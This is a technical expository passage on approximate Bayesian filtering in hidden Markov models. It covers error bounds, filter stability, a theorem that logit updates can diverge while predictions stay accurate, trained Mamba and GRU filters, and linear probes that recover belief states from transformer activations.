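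Suppose the exact filter gives state 1 a probability of 0.90 and an approximate filter gives it 0.70. The KL divergence between these beliefs is 0.116 nats. Mixing moves the beliefs to 0.82 and 0.66, and the KL falls to 0.064. With the emission probabilities of the earlier two-state example, observing A lowers the KL further, to 0.023, but observing B raises it to 0.090. The average, weighted by the true probabilities of A and B, is 0.044.

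Now suppose that each approximation adds at most ε nats of error. What remains of the older errors shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − r per step, so the expected total is at most

ε + (1 − r)ε + (1 − r)²ε + … = ε / r

Regardless of sequence length, the bound is 5ε at a switch probability of 0.1, 50ε at 0.01, and 500ε at 0.001. It becomes useless as switching becomes rare, the setting where Wen and colleagues prove that updates can diverge while predictive KL vanishes.

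Even with frequent switching, the guarantee can be loose. The simplest way to find ε is to take the largest log-ratio between a state's probability before and after the approximation. For the leaky rule that multiplies log-odds by 0.7, this ratio reaches about 1.05 nats in the two-state example, which gives an error bound of 5.2 nats. The rule's actual error is 0.084, even after twenty As and a B.

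Boyen and Koller's experiments show a similar gap. They split the ten variables of a traffic-monitoring model into two groups of five and ran it for 1,000 steps. The KL averaged 0.0007 nats and peaked at 0.065, and each step ran about 15 times faster than exact inference. The theory guaranteed a mixing rate of about 0.00000004, so the bound was 25 million times ε. The average error was much higher, 0.13, when they grouped the variables without regard to how they interact. Observations also reduced the error more than the theorem guarantees, typically making it more variable but much lower on average.

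### Exact filters with different starting beliefs

Research on filter stability considers a single error, a wrong initial belief. Two observers run the exact filter on the same observations, but only one starts with the correct belief. The filter is stable if their beliefs merge over time. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) gives two main reasons this can happen. The hidden process may lose all trace of its starting state, or the observations may carry enough information to correct the initial error.

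In the two-state example, the merging is easy to follow in log-odds. Each symbol adds the same amount to both observers' log-odds, and the mixing step then multiplies the difference by at most 0.8. If one observer starts out 99% sure of state 1 and the other 99% sure of state 2, their log-odds differ by 9.2 at first and by at most 0.11 after twenty steps.

This does not show that a filter with the wrong rule will approach the exact one. Two leaky accumulators with different starting points also converge to each other, at a faster guaranteed rate, because the leak multiplies their difference by 0.7 at every step. But they don't converge to the exact filter, which is far less confident than either of them after twenty As and a B.

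Chigansky and van Handel (2007), in *Model robustness of finite state nonlinear filtering over the infinite time horizon*, explain that an inexact filter is equivalent to an exact filter with a new error added after every step. The total error stays bounded if each new error is bounded and the exact filter also shrinks old errors exponentially. Slower shrinking may not be enough. If an error made t steps ago had shrunk only to 1/t of its original size, the total would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

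They prove a version of this for continuous-time filters that use the wrong transition rates and the wrong observation model. If every hidden state can jump directly to every other, the expected squared error has a bound that holds at all times and goes to zero as the parameters approach the correct ones. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee only for rules close to the Bayesian one, even though a rule far from it may also predict well.

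The same reasoning applies to neural networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks and Universal Approximation of Bayesian Filters*, Bishop and Bonilla (2022) prove that, for any chosen distance, some recurrent network stays within that distance of the exact filter forever, under three main conditions. A finite set of numbers must be enough to run the exact filter, as it is for an HMM. The filter must also shrink errors exponentially on average, and the statistics of the observations must not change over time. The network in their proof approximates the Bayesian update, and its small errors at each step fade before they accumulate.

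The condition on the observations matters because a network approximates the update well only over a limited range of inputs. If the hidden quantity drifts without limit, the exact filter may still recover from a wrong initial belief, but the observations eventually leave that range.

For a fixed number of steps, Bishop and Bonilla's result requires almost no conditions, but it uses a completely different network. The recurrent part stores every observation, and the remaining layers calculate the answer from the stored list. This network has to grow with the length of the sequence, and it never revises a belief. Both designs can match the exact filter as closely as desired over those steps, so a close match does not show which design a network uses. The theorems also show only what networks can do, and Bishop and Bonilla describe the result for unlimited time as "divorced from any training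 procedure".

### Predicting from the last few observations

A predictor can also do well with very little memory. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, study a predictor that sees only the last ℓ observations and makes the best forecast they allow. Let I be the mutual information between past and future, which measures how much knowing the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future. They prove that the average next-observation KL from the full-history forecast to the short-memory forecast is at most

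I / ℓ

In an HMM with K states, the past affects the future only through the hidden state, so the mutual information I between past and future is at most log K. With two states and seven observations, the bound is log 2 / 7, or about 0.099 nats per observation.

The proof considers a predictor that starts with an empty memory and reads ℓ symbols. Each symbol provides information about the symbols that came before the predictor started, and on average the amount equals the KL divergence between its forecast and the full-history forecast. These amounts add up to at most I, so their average over the ℓ steps is at most I/ℓ. A predictor that always has the last ℓ symbols has at least as much information at each of these steps, so it does no worse.

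This argument doesn't require the hidden state to change at random. Sharan and colleagues describe an HMM with n states that repeats a fixed binary string of length n forever. Its mixing rate is zero, so Boyen and Koller's bound is infinite. But the last O(log n) symbols are enough to predict accurately.

Sharan and colleagues prove that for some hard HMMs, no predictor with a window of this kind can beat the guarantee by more than a constant factor. The guarantee can be weak for easier HMMs because it must also cover the hardest ones. In the two-state example, always forecasting 0.5 gives a KL of at most 0.103 nats, barely above the guaranteed average of 0.099. The best seven-symbol predictor does much better than its guarantee, with a KL below 0.02 nats on every sequence, because the influence of earlier symbols fades quickly.

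If there are only two possible symbols, a predictor that uses the last seven can be a table with 128 rows, one for each possible string. At every step it drops the oldest symbol, adds the newest and looks up the forecast. Its forecasts can be nearly right, and an observer could calculate an approximate belief from the seven symbols, but the predictor carries no belief from one step to the next for an update rule to change.

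The quantity I also does not measure how much memory an exact predictor needs. Sharan and colleagues point out that, for some processes, storing everything in the past that matters for the future takes exponentially more bits than I. In such cases, a predictor with a short window can do well on average without most of the information an exact predictor would have to store.

### Accurate choices from distorted beliefs

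Neuroscientists face a related problem when they use people's choices to infer how those people weigh evidence. *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (Barendregt, Josić and Kilpatrick, 2019) studies a task in which an observer watches a field of moving dots. The dots' main direction switches randomly between left and right, and the observer must report the current direction at an unpredictable moment.

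They compared an ideal observer with three simpler models. Each adds up the evidence as the log-odds y between the two directions, and the models differ only in how they discount old evidence. One unit of time is the average interval between switches.

| Model | Treatment of old evidence |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | y moves towards zero at rate 2 sinh(y) |
| Linear | y moves towards zero at rate λy |
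| Cubic | y moves towards zero at rate λ₁y + λ₂y³ |
| Bounded | y does not leak, but cannot go beyond −β or β |

Because sinh(y) grows exponentially, the ideal observer discounts strong beliefs far more heavily than weak ones. The linear model does not do this, and the bounded model instead sets a hard limit on confidence.

The difficulty of the task depends on the evidence strength m, the average amount of information that arrives between switches. At m = 5, solving the equations for long-run accuracy gives 75.4% for the ideal observer and 75.0% for the bounded model with the best β. At m = 50, the figures are 92.5% and 92.4%. The linear model comes closer to the ideal observer when evidence is weak, and the bounded model does when it is strong. Adding the cubic term makes the linear model only slightly more accurate.

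The models' beliefs differ much more than their accuracy. Barendregt and colleagues calculated how often each model holds each value of y, then measured the KL from the ideal observer's distribution to each of the others. This KL compares distributions of beliefs over many trials, not two posteriors on the same trial. When they tuned each model to minimize this KL, the cubic model matched the ideal observer far better than the linear one did, while the bounded model still matched it poorly at every evidence strength. In a simulated trial at m = 50, the bounded model's log-odds also differed most from the ideal observer's.

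The comparison somewhat disadvantages the bounded model. The ideal observer's log-odds can exceed any limit, but the bounded model assigns no probability beyond its bound, so the KL divergence is in principle infinite. The settings that give the best accuracy also differ from those that best match the ideal observer's beliefs. Still, the models' choices depend only on the sign of y, so a correct choice counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99%. Barendregt and colleagues suggest asking people how confident they are, which could distinguish strategies that produce almost the same choices.

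### Averages and invisible errors

Most of these guarantees concern averages over the sequences that a process typically produces. Boyen and Koller warn that the error after a very unlikely series of observations "might be quite large", and in their traffic experiment the peak error was about ninety times the average. Sharan and colleagues say their theorem can be read as a negative result about judging models by average error, since a predictor that misses every long-range dependency can still score well if there are not too many of them. They suggest scoring models only at selected steps, or giving more weight to rare observations.

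Choosing different steps does not help if an error has no effect on the forecasts. Chigansky and Liptser prove in *On a role of predictor in the filtering stability* that an exact filter with a wrong starting belief eventually forecasts the next observation correctly under very weak conditions. The main one is that the starting belief must not rule out a state in which the process might begin. This happens because the next-observation KL, summed over the entire future, cannot exceed the KL between the correct and the wrong starting beliefs. If the process is certain to start in a state the filter gives probability 0.01, the total is at most 4.6 nats.

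Two observers can make the same forecasts even if their beliefs never merge. Baxendale, Chigansky and Liptser, in *Asymptotic stability of the Wonham filter*, analyse a process that moves around a ring of four states, one state at a time, at random moments. An observer sees without noise whether the current state is odd or even, and so sees every move and shifts the whole belief one place around the ring each time. Suppose the process starts in an odd state, and one observer thinks state 1 is 90% likely while another thinks states 1 and 3 are equally likely. Their disagreement never shrinks, although both apply Bayes' rule perfectly. Their forecasts of what they will see are still identical and perfect, because the state changes between odd and even at the same rate everywhere on the ring. Adding any amount of noise to the observations would make their beliefs merge, because neither observer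 could then be sure how many moves had taken place.

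## A proof that updates can diverge while prediction error vanishes

The stability theorems for inexact filters guarantee good predictions only for rules close to the Bayesian rule. Wen and colleagues prove that a rule can also predict well without staying close to it. They compare the exact filter for a simple process with a second filter that updates its logits differently. As the hidden state switches less often, the worst-case distance between the two updates grows without limit, but the two filters' posteriors are still nearly identical on average.

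The distance in this theorem is a distance between logits, which leaves open how far the second filter's beliefs are wrong as probabilities.

### The process and the two filters

The process has K hidden states and is equally likely to start in any of them. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 1 − q, and otherwise moves to one of the other states, all equally likely. State s emits a number from a normal distribution with mean μₛ and standard deviation σ, and the means all differ.

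Both filters store their beliefs as centred logits, which are logits shifted so that they add up to zero. When a number x arrives, both filters add the same score to the logit of each state s,

μₛx/σ² − μₛ²/(2σ²)

and centre the result again. This is the reweighting step, since the score is the log-likelihood up to a common constant. The filters differ only in the mixing step.

Exact mixing turns the logits into probabilities b, allows for a switch,

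m(j) = (1 − q) b(j) + (1 − b(j)) q/(K − 1)

and turns the result back into centred logits. Every m(j) lies between q/(K − 1) and 1 − q, so one state's log-odds over another cannot exceed

L = log((K − 1)(1 − q)/q)

just after mixing. L is the confidence scale of the process. With two states and q = 0.1 it equals log 9, the ceiling in the earlier two-state example, and it grows roughly like log(1/q) as switches become rarer.

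The other filter uses what Wen and colleagues call a radial map. Centred logits form an arrow whose direction records which states the belief favours, and in what proportions, while its length records how strongly. The radial map keeps the direction and shortens the arrow:

R(z) = z · L tanh(αr/L) / r, with r = √2 ‖z‖ and α = 1 − Kq/(K − 1)

‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of the arrow, and the factor √2 makes r equal to the absolute value of the log-odds when there are only two states. For small inputs tanh is nearly linear, so a short arrow shrinks by the factor α. For large inputs tanh levels off at 1, so r never exceeds L after mixing.

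With two states, the radial filter closely approximates the exact one because both have a slope of 1 − 2q near zero and a ceiling of L, the two features that Glaze and colleagues identify in the exact rule. In the earlier two-state example, the radial filter's belief in state 1 after twenty As and a B is 0.603, compared with 0.629 for the exact filter.

With more states, the two maps differ qualitatively. Exact mixing hardly changes the log-odds between two states unless the probability of one is close to the floor of q/(K − 1). The radial map shrinks all the log-odds by the same factor, so a state with a much lower probability than the others also reduces the log-odds between the two most probable states.

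### What the theorems state

The one-step theorem compares the two mixing steps on a single input, which moves outwards as q falls:

z = L · (1/4, −1/4, 0, …, 0)

Such an input is called a witness because it demonstrates the gap. After mixing, the exact and radial maps give different log-odds for the first state over the second. Wen and colleagues prove that this difference, divided by L, tends to ½ − tanh(½), about 0.038, as q goes to zero. Since L grows without limit, so does the difference. At the same input, the KL divergence from the exact probabilities to the radial ones tends to zero.

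The sequence theorem concerns filters that run on the same observations from a uniform starting belief. It compares their posteriors over the hidden states after

H = ⌈log(1/q)/c⌉ + 1

observations, where the brackets mean rounding up. The constant c can be any positive number below d, the smallest value of (μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(2σ²) for any two states. The expected KL from the exact posterior to the radial one tends to zero as q does.

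The quantity d is the average evidence, in nats, that one observation provides for the true state over the state hardest to distinguish from it. When c is below d, a window of H observations provides more than log(1/q) nats on average, which is enough for near-certainty. The window is still very short compared with 1/q, the average time between switches.

Both theorems hold K, the means, σ and c fixed as q goes to zero, so they don't cover processes whose number of states grows, or whose means move closer together, as switching becomes rarer. They also don't imply a gap at ordinary beliefs. For any fixed logits, the two maps converge because both leave the belief unchanged in the limit, so the gap persists only at a witness that moves as q shrinks.

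### The witness with three states

With three states and L = 20, which corresponds to one switch in about 240 million steps, the witness is the logit vector (5, −5, 0), with probabilities of 0.99326, 0.00005 and 0.00669. Exact mixing changes these so little that the log-odds of state 1 over state 2 are still 10.00. For the radial map, r is 10, half of L, so the new length is 20 × tanh(½), or 9.24. This shrinks the logits to (4.62, −4.62, 0) and changes the probabilities to 0.99016, 0.00010 and 0.00974.

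The log-odds of state 1 over state 2 now differ by 0.76, while the two probabilities of state 1 differ by only 0.003. The table shows how the witness changes as L grows.

| L | Log-odds of state 1 over state 2, exact | Same log-odds, radial | Difference | KL, exact to radial (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.00 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 0.0006 |
| 40 | 20.00 | 18.48 | 1.52 | 0.00002 |
| 80 | 40.00 | 36.97 | 3.03 | 0.000000004 |

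The KL falls because softmax flattens out when one state is far ahead. Wen and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Suppose that two sets of logits both put the same state ahead of every other by at least m, and that no log-odds between two states differ by more than R from one set to the other. Then

KL ≤ K(K − 1) R² e⁻ᵐ

At the witness, R is below 2L, and for small q the margin m is at least L/5. The bound is therefore 4K(K − 1)L²e^(−L/5), which goes to zero as L grows because the exponential shrinks faster than L² grows. The bound is very loose at moderate L. With three states, it is 176 nats at L = 20 and 0.017 nats at L = 80.

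### Logit distance and probability distance

The two beliefs at the witness grow closer as probabilities, so a reader who takes "belief" to mean a probability distribution could fairly say that the one-step theorem contains no wrong belief.

But a difference in log-odds can still matter, because it determines how much contrary evidence would overturn the belief. At L = 80, the exact filter needs 40 nats of evidence for state 2 over state 1 before it rates state 2 as more probable, and the radial filter needs only 37. Suppose the next observation favours state 2 over state 1 by 38.5 nats and rules out state 3. The exact filter then gives state 1 a probability of 0.82, and the radial filter gives it 0.18. The KL rises from 0.000000004 to about 0.97 nats. While the process remains in state 1, such an observation practically never happens, so it adds almost nothing to the average.

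*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) relates the two distances for a broad family of networks that end in a softmax. It defines logit distance as the root mean square distance between centred logits, and proves that the KL divergence is never more than half the squared logit distance, so close logits guarantee close probabilities.

The converse requires every probability to stay above some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL. For the witness with L = 20, the smallest probability is about 0.000045, so the bound on the squared logit distance is nearly 5,000, while the true value is 0.29. As L grows, the floor falls so quickly that the bound never prevents the logits from diverging.

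Trained networks can show a similar separation. Nielsen and colleagues trained "student" image classifiers to imitate a teacher, some by minimizing the KL from the teacher's outputs and others by matching its logits. On a dataset of bird images, the KL-trained students named the species as well as the teacher or better. But a linear classifier on their embeddings recovered attributes such as crest colour only slightly more often than the roughly 3% expected by chance. On embeddings from the better group of logit-trained students, the classifier's accuracy was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher's. However, the logit-trained students also had the lower KL, despite being less accurate at naming species, so the comparison isn't quite between students with equally good outputs.

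### Beliefs where the probabilities differ too

The radial rule can also give inaccurate probabilities, as a calculation not reported by Wen and colleagues shows. Suppose L = 20 again and the logits are (6, 4, −10), so that states 1 and 2 are both plausible and state 3 is almost impossible. Exact mixing leaves the log-odds between the first two states at 2.00, and state 1 has a probability of 0.88. The logit vector is long, with r about 17.4, so the radial map multiplies every logit by 0.81. This lowers the log-odds to 1.61 and the probability of state 1 to 0.83. The KL divergence is about 0.009 nats, sixteen times as large as at the witness.

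This error does not vanish as switches become rarer. If the third logit falls in proportion to L while the first two stay 2 apart, as in (L/4 + 1, L/4 − 1, −L/2), the KL tends to about 0.0086 nats. If the third logit falls much faster than L grows, the radial map erases the preference for state 1, and the KL approaches 0.33 nats. In both cases, strong evidence against state 3 moves the filter's probabilities for states 1 and 2 closer together, although that evidence is irrelevant to which of the two is more likely.

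This mistake can't occur with two states, because when they are nearly tied, the whole arrow is short and the radial map barely changes it. At L = 20, the KL from a single radial mixing step is at most about 0.00004 nats for any starting belief, and this maximum goes to zero as L grows. The updates therefore diverge only as logits when there are two states, while with three or more they also differ as probabilities, though not at the witness.

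If the expected KL still goes to zero, beliefs like (6, 4, −10) must be rare at the end of the window. Chigansky (2006), in *Stability of the nonlinear filter for slowly switching Markov chains*, supplies the reason. As switching slows, the exact filter's belief concentrates on the true state, provided that each state has its own emission distribution. For two states and two symbols, the average probability that the filter gives to the less likely state is approximately

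q log(1/q) / D

where D is the average evidence per symbol. Chigansky takes this formula from Khasminskii and Zeitouni (1996), in *Asymptotic filtering for finite state Markov chains*. If symbols are misleading 20% of the time, D is 0.83 nats, and the formula gives about 0.8% at q = 0.001 and 0.002% at q = 0.000001. Its form makes sense, since a switch happens once in every 1/q steps on average, and the filter then needs a number of observations proportional to log(1/q) to change its mind. Khasminskii and Zeitouni also present simple filters that ignore the transition rates entirely and still become optimal in the limit, so inexact rules had succeeded on slowly switching processes long before 2026.

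### How the proof covers whole sequences

To prove the sequence theorem, Wen and colleagues show that the filters agree on typical sequences, then bound how much all other sequences can add to the average KL. The bound is needed because even a few rare sequences with very high KL could keep the average high. The argument for three or more states is as follows.

1. The hidden state probably stays the same throughout the window. The chance of a switch is at most Hq, which goes to zero because H grows only like log(1/q). With three states, means one standard deviation apart, c = 0.225 and L = 20, the window has 87 observations and the chance of a switch is about one in three million.
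2. Without a switch, each observation adds a steady part, which favours the true state, and a random part. The radial filter's logits are then U times a fixed signal vector plus V times a fixed noise vector. At each step, mixing multiplies U and V by the same factor below 1. The observation then adds 1 to U and a random draw from a standard normal distribution to V.
3. A single bound controls the noise. The shrinking factors depend on past noise, so V is not an ordinary weighted sum of independent draws. But a later draw never has less weight than an earlier one, and it follows that V is never larger than twice the biggest running total of the unweighted draws. One standard inequality limits that maximum for the whole window at once. Except with a probability of at most 1/L³, V stays of order √(L log L).
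4. The signal outgrows the noise. For small x, tanh x is about x − x³/3, so mixing shortens an arrow of length r by about r³/(3L²), while each observation adds a roughly constant amount. These balance when r is of order L^(2/3). That is larger than the noise, so the true state ends up ahead of every rival by a margin of this order.
5. The exact filter is even more certain. It weighs every possible history of hidden states, including those with switches. With high probability, the histories that stay in a wrong state and those that contain a switch have so little combined weight that the true state's log-odds over any rival are at least L/2 − log K.
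6. Both filters now put the same state far ahead. The softmax inequality limits the KL to a constant times L² multiplied by an exponentially small factor, and this product goes to zero.
7. On all remaining sequences the KL is at most 2L. After mixing, neither filter has log-odds above L, and the final observation adds the same score to both. The probability of these sequences is roughly 1/L³, so they contribute only about 2/L² to the average.

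With two states, the signal and the noise lie along the same line, so the fourth step needs a different argument. Wen and colleagues show that both filters very probably reach log-odds of at least 3 log log(1/q) in favour of the true state. This bound grows extremely slowly, but it is enough for the softmax inequality.

The estimates for three or more states also imply that, on a typical sequence, the log-odds in the exact filter's internal state reach at least about L/2, while those in the radial filter's are only of order L^(2/3). The gap between their logits therefore grows with L on ordinary data too, not only at the specially chosen witness.

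### Simulations with two, four and eight states

Wen and colleagues simulated both filters for K = 2, 4 and 8 states, with neighbouring means one standard deviation apart and L between 8 and 128. Each setting had 4,096 sequences. At L = 128, the average distance between the filters' centred logits was about 69 for two states, 94 for four and 112 for eight.

The KL divergence between the posteriors fell in all three cases, but at very different speeds. From L = 32 to L = 128, the fitted trend fell by a factor of nearly four million for two states, about 13 for four and little more than 2 for eight. With eight states, q fell from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁵ over the same range. The theorem holds for any fixed K, but with eight states the convergence is too slow to matter for any real process.

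Wen and colleagues selected these three cases after running a larger planned set of simulations. Four of the five configurations in the original set met their criterion for both trends. In the fifth, which had eight unevenly spaced states, the data were inconclusive about whether the KL was falling.

For L of 32 or more, the simulations also don't test the hardest part of the task, recovering from a switch. None of the sampled sequences contained one, even when Wen and colleagues doubled the sequence length. In all of these settings, a plain leaky accumulator had a lower average KL than the radial filter because it never had to recover.

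### Simple rules on short and long sequences

To find out whether the tanh shape matters, Wen and colleagues compared four rules for the two-state process, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. All four add the same evidence to the log-odds and differ only in mixing:

- The tanh rule is the radial map for two states.
- The clipped rule multiplies the log-odds by 1 − 2q and cuts them off at L and −L.
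- The affine rule multiplies them by 1 − 2q without a cut-off.
- The identity rule leaves them unchanged and so adds up all the evidence forever.

They measured the KL divergence from the exact filter after a final mixing step, so it compares beliefs about the state that will emit the next observation. The short sequences have the length given in the theorem with c = 1, and the long ones have 8/q observations, enough for about eight switches.

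| q | Observations | Tanh | Clipped | Affine | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 7 | 0.0060 | 0.0013 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 1/256 | 2,048 | 0.0064 | 0.0014 | 5.53 | 14.54 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 0.00017 | 0.0032 | 0.244 | 0.915 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.00017 | 0.0032 | 0.406 | 10.28 |

After seven observations at q = 1/256, even the identity rule has an error of only 0.084 nats, so a low score on sequences this short is weak evidence for any particular rule. On the long sequences, the two rules with a ceiling are as accurate as they were on the short ones, but the affine rule's error grows seventyfold and the identity rule's error grows even more. The large errors may be understated, because Wen and colleagues cut off all probabilities at 10⁻¹⁵ before calculating the KL.

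The ceiling matters more than the exact shape of the curve. Clipping is more accurate than tanh at q = 1/256 and less accurate at q = 1/8. The tanh rule's short-sequence error is about 35 times as large at q = 1/256 as at q = 1/8, although by the theorem it eventually goes to zero as q shrinks. Wen and colleagues do not say how small the switch probability q must be before the decline begins.

Like the leaky rule in the earlier two-state example, the affine rule becomes far too confident between switches. At q = 1/256, its log-odds approach 256 during a long stay in one state, whereas the exact filter's never exceed 5.54 after mixing. If the state then switched and every observation brought average evidence for the new state, the exact filter would favour the new state after three observations and the affine rule after about 89. In the simulations, the affine rule favoured the wrong state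 at the end of 18% of the long sequences.

Wen and colleagues also prove that no straight line reproduces exact mixing for two states. Any line is off by at least about 3q/16 at one or more of the log-odds 0, log 2 and 2 log 2. But this amount vanishes as q goes to zero, so it cannot account for errors of several nats. Those errors occur because the affine rule still has large log-odds after a switch, when they are wrong.

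Some leaky rules would do better. The affine rule takes its slope from the exact rule near zero, but an accumulator can leak faster than that. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015) reports that, in the continuous-time version of the task, a linear rule with the best leak chooses the right state almost as often as the exact rule. As in the moving-dots task, though, good choices do not guarantee correct confidence.

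### Trained Mamba and GRU models

The theorems concern filters that Wen and colleagues specified by hand. To see whether trained networks reach the same accuracy, they trained several small models, each with about 20,000 parameters, on the two-state process at six switch probabilities from 1/8 to 1/256. The models were a two-block Mamba, a one-block Mamba, a model that saw only a fixed window of recent observations, and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), an older and widely used recurrent network.

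A model scores 0 if its KL equals that of a trained recurrence similar to Mamba's but with a single number as its memory, and 1 if its KL equals that of the tanh rule. A model that does better than the tanh rule scores above 1. Wen and colleagues decided in advance that the two-block Mamba model should score at least 0.5 for five of the six switch probabilities. The table shows the results for models trained to predict the next observation and tested on short sequences.

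| q | Mamba, two blocks | GRU | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | −1.59 | 0.61 | −2.75 |
| 1/16 | −0.09 | 1.00 | −1.17 |
| 1/32 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| 1/64 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 0.68 |
| 1/128 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| 1/256 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.87 |

The Mamba model reached the threshold four times out of six, so it missed the criterion. The scale partly explains the poor result at q = 1/8, where the two reference points are only 0.0015 nats apart and small errors produce large negative scores. The two misses lie 5.4 and 2.8 standard errors below the threshold, so chance does not explain them. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models directly on the exact filter's probabilities, all of them passed at every switch probability.

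The results changed when the models, which had trained on at most eight observations, were tested on sequences of up to 2,048. The GRU still passed at four of the six switch probabilities after ordinary training and at all six after training on the exact probabilities. After ordinary training, the two-block Mamba model passed at two, and the one-block model passed at none, with an average score as low as −32.65 at q = 1/8. After training on the exact probabilities, neither Mamba model passed at any. A model can therefore match the exact filter almost perfectly at the length it trained on without having a rule that works on much longer sequences.

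The short training sequences may have contributed to these failures. At q = 1/256, only about 2% of seven-observation sequences contain a switch, so the models had little training in recovering from one. The GRU did better under the same training conditions, which suggests that the architecture also matters. The scores measure only the models' output probabilities, not whether any of the networks learned the radial rule. Wen and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish that the theorem applies to trained models.

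### When a wrong update must cost something

The theorems show by counterexample that a large internal error does not by itself imply bad predictions. They do not establish when an internal error can be ignored, for example after someone compresses a network. Which internal errors must make predictions worse is still an open question.

The affine rule looks like a case where they must, but Wen and colleagues have not completed the proof. They show that if the exact filter assigns high probability to the true state and a rule gives the other state more probability, the rule incurs a penalty of at least 3/80 of a nat at that step. They still need to prove that this happens at the end of a fixed share of long sequences, however rare switches become. It requires a switch recent enough that the affine rule still gives the old state more probability, but old enough that the exact filter again assigns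 high probability to the true state. In their simulations, this share rose from 8% at q = 1/32 to 19% at q = 1/4,096.

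## Reading posteriors from the activations of trained networks

Scores like those of the trained Mamba and GRU models measure output probabilities, so they cannot show whether a network holds a posterior. To look for one, researchers train a network on a process whose exact posterior they can calculate, and then try to recover that posterior from the activations. They usually do this with a linear probe, a regression of the form

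b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the activation vector at one position, b is the exact belief state after the same observations, and W and c are the fitted weights. The network itself never sees b, because it trains only on predicting the next symbol.

### Mess3 and its fractal

Shai and colleagues introduced this test for transformers in 2024 using a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol matching its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

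Each new symbol maps the triangle into a smaller one near the corner of the state that favours that symbol. Suppose state 1 favours the symbol A. After an A, an observer who was certain of state 1 still gives it a probability of 0.99. One who was certain of state 2 now gives 0.37 to state 1 and 0.59 to state 2. Each further symbol shrinks the result again in one of three ways, so the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The latest symbol determines a belief's rough position in the triangle, and earlier symbols determine the finer details.

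The transformer read sequences of ten symbols and had four layers, each with one attention head, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Shai and colleagues ran every possible sequence through it and fitted a probe to the last layer's residual stream. The recovered beliefs formed the same fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02.

They also checked that the fractal was not an artefact of the regression. A probe fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence was paired with the wrong one, the probe put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell along with the prediction loss.

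However, Mess3 is an easy case, because the belief can be calculated from the forecast of the next symbol. The forecast probability of each symbol is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the state that favours it. For sequences of three symbols, a linear probe given only the logits of a perfect forecaster would explain about 99% of the variance in the exact belief. A transformer's last layer has to supply those logits, so if we already know the outputs are right, we learn little from finding the Mess3 fractal there.

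### Beliefs that the next symbol does not reveal

The Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, is a harder test. It has five hidden states: the start of a block, a first bit of 0, a first bit of 1, a third bit that will be 0, and a third bit that will be 1. An observer who knows the process is in any one of the first three states gives 0 and 1 equal probability as the next bit. The next-bit forecast is a single number, while a belief over the five states takes four, so at any step most of the belief cannot be recovered from the forecast.

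Shai and colleagues recovered the geometry of these beliefs by fitting one probe to all the layers together, but could not recover it from any single layer, including the last. Distances between beliefs in the activations closely matched distances between the exact beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-symbol forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished beliefs that lead to the same forecast, which the Mess3 experiment could not show.

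The weak result in the last layer is expected, since that layer only has to encode the current forecast. A probe on all layers has several times as many weights as a probe on one layer, so comparing them is not quite fair.

### Several beliefs at once

A model of natural language would have to track many hidden variables at once, and a joint belief about all of them would need far more numbers than the residual stream holds. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks save space by storing a separate belief about each variable. They combined three Mess3 processes with two Bloch Walk processes, which use four symbols each and can be generated by a single qubit. At each step the network saw one of 432 tokens. Each token stood for a combination of five symbols, one from each process, but the network was given no indication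 that the tokens had parts.

A three-dimensional vector describes each of the five processes, so a joint description has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, of which 242 can vary. Separate descriptions vary in only two dimensions each, or ten in total. The processes are independent, so the joint belief is always the product of the separate ones, and storing them separately loses no information.

The trained network closely matched the separate description. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations, compared with about 100 before training and the 135 that the joint description would require. Linear probes recovered all five beliefs. This network had a 120-dimensional residual stream, too small for the joint description, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

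Shai and colleagues looked for where each belief was stored by varying the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed. The directions that responded to different processes were nearly orthogonal. The five sets of responses needed 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when measured together. Simple recurrent networks also used far fewer dimensions than a joint description requires, though wider ones used about 16 rather than ten.

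The output layer may explain part of this result. The probability of a token is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Such sums need at most 12 dimensions, with two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol one. A network can therefore forecast well with about 12 dimensions in its last layer, even if it has no general tendency to keep its beliefs about different processes separate. After training, the token embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, also had about 12 significant dimensions, before any processing of context. As in Mess3, each process's next-symbol distribution determined the belief about it, so the experiment did not test whether networks represent parts of a belief that don't affect the next-token distribution.

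Separate beliefs can also be enough when the processes influence one another. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbols from earlier processes changed how later ones behaved. An observer can read those symbols from the tokens, and so can still update each belief separately. The network again used about ten dimensions.

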